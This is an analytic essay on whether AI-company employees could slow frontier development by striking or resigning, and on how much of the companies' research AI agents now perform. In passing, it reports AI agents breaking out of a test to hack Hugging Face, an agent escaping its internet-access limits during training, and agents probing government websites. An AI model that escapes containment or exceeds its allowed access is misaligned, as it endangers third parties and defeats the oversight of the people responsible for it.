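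OpenAI's staff won their dispute with the board faster. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Over the next few days, more than 700 employees, about 95% of the staff, signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign, and warning that they might otherwise leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary that Altman would run. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the directors who had removed him kept his seat.

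The board had good reason to believe the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who came. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology, so staff could have continued much the same work there. Many also stood to lose money without Altman, because his absence endangered a planned sale of employees' shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If the board had held out, it would have lost nearly everyone who understood the files it still held.

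The staff made this threat to restore a chief executive, not to slow the work. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that several employees known for their concerns about safety, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, appear not to have signed, although Leike called on the board to resign.

Employees who want slower development can't make the same threat. The staff who threatened to leave in 2023 could have kept their pay and their research by moving, but moving to a rival does little to slow the frontier. To slow it, employees would have to stay away from frontier work altogether. They would be giving up much more, so managers have more reason to doubt that they would do it. Losing the pay will matter less to people who are already rich, as many of Anthropic's staff may be once they can sell their shares.

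### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that society might need "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. According to Financial Express (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed the letter by September.

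Many managers signed this letter, whereas the Maven letter set staff against their managers. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's Shane Legg. The signatories wrote that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone, so they appealed to the government, but they did not promise to stop working if it ignored them.

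Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier companies (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). If the same share of every company's researchers stopped work for six months and then came back, the economists' formula gives a delay of seven to nine days, both for each company and for the frontier. This assumes equal weights for labour and compute and an elasticity of 1.

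A random tenth of the staff could do little to slow frontier development by stopping work. The delay would be longer if those who stopped included the signatories who run their companies' research.

### A resignation in protest

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then, from earlier that year, at Anthropic, which he had thought was more cautious. In a post quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Unlike most people who have left AI companies, he said he was quitting the industry, so no rival gained what he knew.

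Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems act as their makers intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan for making a superintelligent system safe. He thought the risk from existing models was low.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace frontier development, and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do likewise. The timing suggests that the resignation mattered, but it wasn't the only pressure on them. Amodei had already signed the July letter, and in late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had published an alarming report on the Hugging Face hack. Coxon told The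 Wall Street Journal that METR's report had shaken him.

Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, two weeks after Coxon left. He was one pre-training researcher among thousands of employees, so his departure was unlikely to delay it. His resignation could slow development only by changing what other people decided, and those effects are much harder to trace than the direct effect of losing one employee.

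### Influence on OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strong AI safety regulation. Some of OpenAI's researchers openly criticised the group. In September Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, citing The New York Times, quotes an internal message in which he wrote that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here".

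*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and credits employees. Greg Casar, a congressman who campaigns against the group, claimed some of the credit for progressives outside the company. Brockman's own words support Lovely's account better, but he may have had both the employees and the progressives in mind.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said the pace of its own technology's progress drove its positions.

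People close to the companies gave Curi a third explanation. Executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable after the year's safety incidents and a political backlash, and they wanted to shape the rules. All three explanations could be partly right. Researchers had the most influence when their demands also suited a company that needed to look responsible.

Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff pressure works because companies fear losing people and finding it harder to hire. One of OpenAI's investors told Curi much the same. If they are right, the threat of departures can change a company's policy even when those departures would delay the company by only a few weeks. But backing an audit bill is a much smaller concession for OpenAI than stopping a training run would be, so these successes are weak evidence that staff could win a slowdown.

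### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that all three worked on safety and had criticised the industry in public. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Wang had coined the term "pacing".

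The Journal's fuller account appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected that someone had leaked details of its models' internal design to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Its security staff asked to see the three researchers' phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him. A week later, managers dismissed all three in separate meetings.

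The researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies passing secrets to reporters. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR. He said managers dismissed him over how he communicated with METR but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces.

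Wang said her managers gave a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruitment work and had asked the IT department to remove it. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise on outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed with these recommendations. But it said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

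OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company punished a real offence or used one as an excuse. It may have legal reasons for not saying, as thezvi acknowledges. In 2024, OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since done some of what the three asked for. OpenAI ran a trial in which staff from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had removed some of the findings it could share. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, except to information such as the design of its models. Both companies had promised something similar before the dismissals, so the letter may have changed little.

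The dismissals show that having scarce skills doesn't protect everyone. OpenAI was willing to lose three well-known specialists at once, possibly because they worked on monitoring its models rather than training them, so no run depended on them from day to day. Korbak also said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns, and people with that fear are unlikely to organise a refusal.

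### No strike has stopped a training run

Wang urged OpenAI's remaining employees to take a stand against such dismissals, but there are no public reports of a walkout. As of early December 2026, there is also no public record of a strike or mass refusal that stopped a frontier training run at any company.

Staff at Google DeepMind have come closest to advocating a strike. Sofia Liguori, an engineer there who used AI to manage electricity grids, stopped working the day after Google announced its Pentagon contract in April. She used sick leave and holiday for what she called a personal "sick-out", then resigned in October over the company's military work. HR NEWS quotes her as regretting that her colleagues had not done the same: "We should have gone on strike this year." A union drive is under way at DeepMind's London office.

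People who don't build models also protested this autumn. In September about 14,000 security guards in California voted to authorise a strike, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They work for contractors and guard the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce. Guards with access to the premises count as insiders, but a strike would close offices rather than data centres, so a training run could continue with engineers monitoring it remotely.

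In November a protester using the name Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Callender wants Anthropic to stop developing AI and spend most of its money lobbying for a treaty. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) doesn't describe Callender as an employee.

Small refusals may well go unreported. An engineer who dislikes a project can ask for a transfer, and a manager who values the engineer will often agree. After the dismissals, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, suggested that staff at AI companies start slowing frontier development themselves: "Take a long lunch, call your mom, call me!" She was presumably joking, but if a few hundred people did it, outsiders would be unable to distinguish the slowdown from ordinary delays.

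### Pauses that managers ordered

There are no strikes to study, so the best evidence of how much a stoppage disrupts development comes from pauses that managers ordered after the safety incidents of 2026. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training procedure reinforces whatever behaviour earned a good score.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at preparing its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause. The company stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills, and for several weeks it stopped using the training tasks it considered riskiest.

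OpenAI ordered a broader pause in September. On the 20th, an agent in one of its training runs got past the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run, then announced it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools, including training and testing, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume the work once it was confident in its new safeguards.

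OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of a new flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement to CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

The table shows what each company released afterwards. Release dates up to 22 September come from 9to5Mac, AFP and Reuters.

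| Company | What stopped | For how long | What it released afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August; planned start not public | GPT-6 Astra, probably too soon to have used much of this run |
| Anthropic, summer | External hacking tests and the riskiest training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
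| OpenAI, from late September | Work in which its most capable models used tools | Not public | GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September; GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol by late November |

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol within days of the September announcement, which it could do during a pause in training because the model was already trained. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence of the pause's effect. thezvi's *AI #196*, written at Thanksgiving, about two months after the pause was announced, mentions that OpenAI had released it. Either OpenAI had resumed training by then or it had already trained most of the model before the pause. OpenAI had planned to release a new flagship in October and did so by late November, so customers saw a delay of less than two months.

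In *AI #197*, thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. The pause may have contributed, but there is no evidence that it did, and new safeguards can make a model less useful without a pause.

Nobody outside the companies knows their original schedules, so these dates don't show how long each pause delayed them. Two weeks is a reasonable upper limit for the delay from OpenAI's first pause, if nothing else was holding the company up. The September pause may also have been only partial. Pre-training doesn't involve tools, so OpenAI's wording may have allowed it to continue.

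A pause costs money as well as time, because most compute bills continue. Based on Tom's Hardware's estimate of Anthropic's spending on research and training compute in the first half of 2026, leaving all of that compute idle for two weeks would have wasted about $456 million. Anthropic's actual pause surely cost much less, since it affected only some training tasks and the company could use the machines for other work.

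### Why a pause costs less than a walkout

During a pause in training, the company keeps its staff, who can investigate the problem, write code, plan experiments and analyse earlier results. Some of this work saves time later. The people who understand the run are also there to monitor it when it restarts from its latest checkpoint.

Suppose a training run must stop for two weeks, and its team uses the time to prepare tests that would otherwise have taken a week after training. The model is only one week late. If the team instead goes on strike for those two weeks, and managers stop the run because nobody is there to watch it, no tests get prepared and the model is at least two weeks late. The team may also need two or three more days to catch up when it returns. If the team resigns and the company needs three months to hire and train another, the model is three months late.

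Managers also choose what to pause and when. They can let a run reach a convenient point, keep the most urgent projects going and give the spare chips to customers. Strikers would have reason to choose the moment that would hurt the company most. After a strike, people might also no longer trust each other, which would slow their work for longer than the strike lasted.

A refusal that stopped the same work for the same time would therefore probably harm a company at least as much as the pauses of 2026 did. The pauses are weaker evidence of how likely a refusal is to stop that work. Managers can halt every run in the company with one decision, but a tenth of the staff can do so only if they include people nobody else can replace. During a refusal, managers might also keep a run going with fewer people and accept a higher risk that it fails.

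### The replacement argument

Many people who worry about AI but work on it believe that refusing would make things worse. They argue that if a careful engineer refuses to work on a dangerous model, the company will give the job to someone less careful. The model will then arrive at about the same time, with nobody there to notice its dangers. Companies make the same argument about each other. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic believe that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

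The argument that refusal achieves little because someone else will do the work is strongest for one person in an ordinary job. The company can usually fill the job within months, and people who share the refuser's worries are less likely to apply. When safety researchers left OpenAI one at a time in 2024, Kokotajlo thought that each departure weakened the minority of worried staff who stayed. The argument can also apply to companies, since the Pentagon found other contractors for Project Maven after Google withdrew.

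The argument for staying, that a less careful engineer would take the job, is weaker for people who are hard to replace. A company that needs a year to find another research leader loses something in that year, even if the successor worries little about safety. The argument also assumes that the careful engineer can do some good by staying. Balesni and Korbak stayed at OpenAI and argued for models whose reasoning people could monitor, until the company dismissed them. But if OpenAI's researchers are right that they influenced its policy, they could do so because they still worked there.

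Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* replies that scarce staff should act together. A company can replace one researcher, but if a dozen of the best threaten to leave at once, it will want to negotiate. They wouldn't need a recognised union, because US labour law protects even two employees who act together over their working conditions. A company can't legally dismiss them for striking over those conditions, although it can hire permanent replacements.

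Some safety demands, such as better whistleblower protection or more staff for safety teams, could count as demands about working conditions. So could objections to AI that would automate the researchers' own jobs. Strikers with purely political demands would lose their protection against dismissal. Astral Codex Ten argues that this hardly matters, because no company would want to dismiss dozens of people it couldn't replace. However, the law doesn't cover supervisors, which could exclude many of the research leaders whose absence would slow a company most.

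If employees at rival companies acted together, they would have an answer to the argument that a rival will do the work anyway. Astral Codex Ten gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI's managers want to build a model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make it harder to monitor. The managers say that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's staff then ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike rather than build such a model. If they would, neither company has to fear that the other will build it first.

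Such a pact could delay the frontier much longer than a strike at one company. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI was about three weeks behind Anthropic on Epoch AI's index, and Google was about four and a half months behind. A strike at Anthropic alone could therefore have delayed the frontier by about three weeks at most. If staff at OpenAI had also refused, and Google had been the next to catch up, the limit would have been about four and a half months. It would have been lower if another company, perhaps Moonshot AI, had caught up before Google.

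Astral Codex Ten concedes that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model, and that a pact of this kind might be illegal. A law would bind every company in the country, including those whose staff did not want to strike, so worried employees have reason to use their influence on legislation, as the signatories of the July letter did. The bills that OpenAI backed in Illinois and California suggest that employees can have some effect on legislation.

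The events of 2023 show that AI staff can defeat their board within five days when nearly all of them want the same thing. No proposal to slow development has had that much support. About a tenth of frontier staff signed a letter in favour of being able to slow down, many of them alongside their bosses, and far fewer have given up a job for that cause.

Staff who are still undecided may not have long to decide, because a strike is a much weaker threat if the company's own models can do the strikers' work. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI could start to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027.

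## Companies' own measurements: how much research AI systems now do

Resignations and strikes should do less harm if AI systems can do the missing people's work. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their research and engineering is done by AI systems. The figures range from lines of code to the running time of agents, and nearly all come from internal records that outsiders can't check.

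### Who writes the code

For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic counted the lines of code that its staff had merged into its production software and traced as many as it could to Claude. Claude's share was more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The true share may be higher, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and because other software, rather than people, produced some of the rest.

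People who argue about the share of code written by AI often count different code. Anthropic's leaders have said the share at their company is 90% or more, but they include scripts and experiments that never reach production. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed a similar claim that was circulating. An Anthropic spokesperson gave a range of 70% to 90% in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

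The newest figure comes from Anthropic's prospectus, which says Claude made more than 90% of "contributions" to the company's code in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or say what share of Claude's code is used without human changes. Some of the rise since May may therefore be a change in what Anthropic counted.

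The amount of code has grown even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. For the third quarter, the company reported an average of more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. A few engineers running many agents could raise the average without changing the typical engineer's output much, so the two figures may not be comparable. Anthropic called even the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

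Engineers still decide what Claude should write, and they review the results. Claude's share of the code therefore doesn't show how much the company could build without its engineers.

### Who leads the research

Anthropic's second measure covers research as a whole. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports the company's claim that Claude "leads" about a quarter of this work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic rates work by how far Claude carries it out, and people still supervise the work rated as led by Claude. The company used its own models to make the ratings, which might be too generous or too harsh towards work by a similar model. Only a comparison with ratings by people would show whether they are.

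A quarter of the work doesn't necessarily produce a quarter of the progress, either. Losing Claude would slow Anthropic by less than 26% if it leads mostly routine projects, and by more if it leads the projects that the rest of the work depends on.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and found Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of ratings are a thin basis for that forecast, particularly if the remaining work is harder to automate.

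### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company next aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

For one of the measures behind the announcement, OpenAI added up the hours its researchers' coding agents ran, converted them into eight-hour workdays and compared the total with the days people worked. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, while before June there had been fewer agent workdays than human ones. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets this ratio as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, rather than how many researchers they could replace.

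An agent's hour may produce a useful experiment or nothing. If it were worth as much as a researcher's hour, agents would supply 76% of OpenAI's effective research labour. That share would fall to 61% if an agent's hour were worth half as much, and to 24% if it were worth a tenth. OpenAI doesn't say what an agent's hour is worth, and it counts some managers and support staff as researchers.

The company also had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded and sort tasks by how long a person would have needed. The results leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. An intervention might be a one-line correction or an afternoon's work.

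Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded without corrections in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Although this looks better than OpenAI's figure, it isn't evidence that Claude needs less help than OpenAI's agents, because another copy of Claude judged the sessions and the two companies sorted their tasks differently.

### An outside check on Anthropic

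The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed about 15 staff and examined data on unreleased models. It found that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the present speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Staff said most of AI's contribution came from assisting people rather than working alone.

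Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Readers can't check much of this and have to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster, which may well be true.

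Even so, METR's access was useful, because a company can choose wording that is accurate but uninformative. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version of the same report to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

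Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR does. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as without any AI. In polls for METR's assessment, users of the best internal model put the figure at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing.

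But exaggeration may not explain the whole gap between 12 and two. A researcher who finishes the coding in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for chips, for colleagues and for the experiment to run.

### Where agents fall short

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases is a very small sample, and the companies behind both models have since released stronger ones.

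Anthropic got a much better result in April, when it had Claude agents work on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. But their solution didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

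The scoring rules probably explain much of the difference. Agents can try hundreds of variations when they can compare them by a numerical score. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, experts made the final judgment on whether the work answered the question.

Another Anthropic test suggests that its models' research judgement is improving but uneven. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models for the next step. Its best model in April beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be able to help an average researcher recover from a poor choice without being able to replace a very good researcher.

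### How AI labour changes the delay

METR's estimate allows a rough calculation of how much of Anthropic's effective research labour comes from AI. If the pace of research has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would work at 60% of its present pace without AI. In the economists' formula, with equal weights for labour and compute, AI's share of the labour would then be 64% if the elasticity is 1, or 57% if it is 0.5. If the pace has instead risen by a factor of 1.3 to 3, METR's wider range, the share is between a third and nearly four-fifths. The calculation assumes that compute for experiments stays the same. It also assumes that AI gave no help in the earlier period, which isn't quite true.

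Suppose AI supplies 60% of a company's research labour and people supply 40%. If AI can substitute for people, losing 20% of the staff reduces labour by 8% and slows progress by about 4%. Over six months the company falls about a week behind, compared with 19 days in the earlier example.

Whether AI can replace people matters even more after a large loss of staff. The table again assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and compute, equal weights and a six-month absence. In the middle row, human and AI labour are partial substitutes, combined as human labour to the power 0.4 times AI labour to the power 0.6.

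| How people and AI combine | 20% of staff leave | 80% of staff leave |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the missing people's work | 7 days | 1.1 months |
| AI can do some of it | 8 days | 1.7 months |
| AI is useful only under human direction, and those who stay can't direct more of it | 19 days | 3.3 months |

The first row can't be right for very large losses. It implies that a company with no human staff would still make progress at 77% of its old pace, but OpenAI's agents needed help on most of their longer successful tasks. For a modest loss, it may be roughly right in routine engineering.

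If AI could do the missing work, a company could also run more agents. Replacing the lost 8% of labour would take about 13% more work from them. The value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. At that average rate, use grew by 13% in less than a week. A company with enough compute is therefore unlikely to run short of agents after resignations, and more likely to run short of people who know what the agents should do.

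Suppose 20 of a company's 200 researchers direct all its AI agents and all its other research. If ten of them leave and the other ten can't take on more work, effective labour halves. After six months the company is more than seven weeks behind, although it lost only 5% of its researchers. If the remaining ten could each direct 50% more work, the delay would be about three and a half weeks.

In the longer run, AI that speeds up research leads to better AI, which speeds up research again. Cunningham and colleagues examine whether this feedback could sustain itself. It could if each improvement led to another at least as large, but ideas get harder to find and experiments still need compute. The question remains open because the only estimate they found of how well compute replaces researchers was inconclusive. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't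 confident because its view had changed several times during the assessment.

If AI models help build their successors, a company would find it harder to catch up after losing staff. A company whose headcount and chip supply grow on schedule can clear a backlog, because the added resources arrive even if this year's work is unfinished. If the growth comes from its own models, a lost month also delays the better models that would have done later research. The company would stay a month behind, and that month would amount to more progress as research sped up.

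### The people who direct and check

Some evidence already suggests that AI companies depend more on the people who direct and check agents. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code, and that staff now have more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a tiny part of what agents produce. Neither company has published how many people direct and check agents, so the idea that the group is small is a conjecture.

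Automated checking could reduce this dependence. Anthropic found that an AI reviewer would have caught in advance about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. People or other checks would have had to find the rest.

AI may also remove some older kinds of dependence on individuals. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days. With this kind of help, a company is harmed less when the few people who usually diagnose such failures leave, though it still needs someone who can tell whether the diagnosis is right.

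Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it might soon reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress due to AI, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). But it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude design and build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding. If Anthropic keeps requiring that oversight, the departure of the people who provide it could stop work even if Claude were able to continue without them.

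### The models and the machines they run on

An outage can make all of a company's AI agents unavailable at once. On 10 June 2025, an update to OpenAI's servers disconnected many of its chips, and ChatGPT and the service for software developers were unreliable for most of the day. There are no public figures for how much research OpenAI lost. If AI supplied 60% of research labour and people carried on without it, a full day's outage would set research back by about nine hours. The delay would be longer if people had forgotten how to do the work themselves or spent the day waiting for the agents to come back online.

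A company might also have to withdraw a model because it is unsafe. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause that OpenAI announced in late September covered work in which its most capable models used tools. This was separate from its summer pause in reinforcement learning. Coding agents can do little without tools, so if the pause applied to researchers' own assistants, the researchers would have had to use weaker models. At the same 60% share, two weeks with no AI help would set a company back about five days, so it matters whether the company has an older model to fall back on.

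OpenAI's experience in August suggests that researchers can switch to other models when one is restricted. After new security rules restricted Astra, its most capable model, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning and experiments with Astra fell by 59.2% within a week. Researchers assigned 17.2% more chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures don't measure whether the replacement work was equally valuable.

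Agents also make a loss of compute more harmful, because the same kinds of chips run both the experiments and the agents. Under the formula, a company with only human labour that loses a fifth of its compute progresses about 11% more slowly. If AI supplies 60% of the labour and the company responds to the same loss by cutting agents and experiments equally, labour also falls by 12% and progress slows by 16%. Having more AI labour may therefore protect a company against staff departures but leave it more exposed to a fire or to a supplier ending its contract.

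Relying on a single model could create another weakness, although this is conjecture. Different engineers make different mistakes, but copies of the same model may repeat one mistake throughout the company's code. If that model also reviews the code, it may miss the mistake each time.

### Code that no employee wrote

Engineers probably learn less about how a program works by reviewing Claude's code than by writing it themselves, especially when they have dozens of programs to review. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks" and added, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore." This is one anecdote, and there doesn't seem to be a public measure of how well staff at either company understand their code.

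Suppose an agent creates a file and changes it nine times, while an engineer changes it once. Avelino and colleagues' truck factor formula gives the engineer a score of 2.7, below the 3.293 needed to count as an author. If agents had written most of a project's files this way, its truck factor would be zero before anyone left. In practice, the records may name the engineer who ran the agent as the author of every change. The calculated truck factor would then look healthy even if nobody had read the code closely.

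Staff may also learn less from each other. OpenAI reports fewer requests in one of its main channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help researchers with their experiments. An Anthropic employee said that each favour now asked of Claude is "a lost bid for human collaboration". Tacit knowledge spread partly through these conversations, so with fewer of them, more of it may stay with one person. However, OpenAI's researchers are evidently getting answers faster, and a method they describe to an agent in writing may be easier to recover than one they explained aloud.

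A new engineer can now also ask an agent to explain unfamiliar code. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own, and about as easy for another engineer to build on. People who maintain ordinary software may therefore be easier to replace than before. But an agent can't explain what nobody recorded, such as why a departed researcher distrusted a result.
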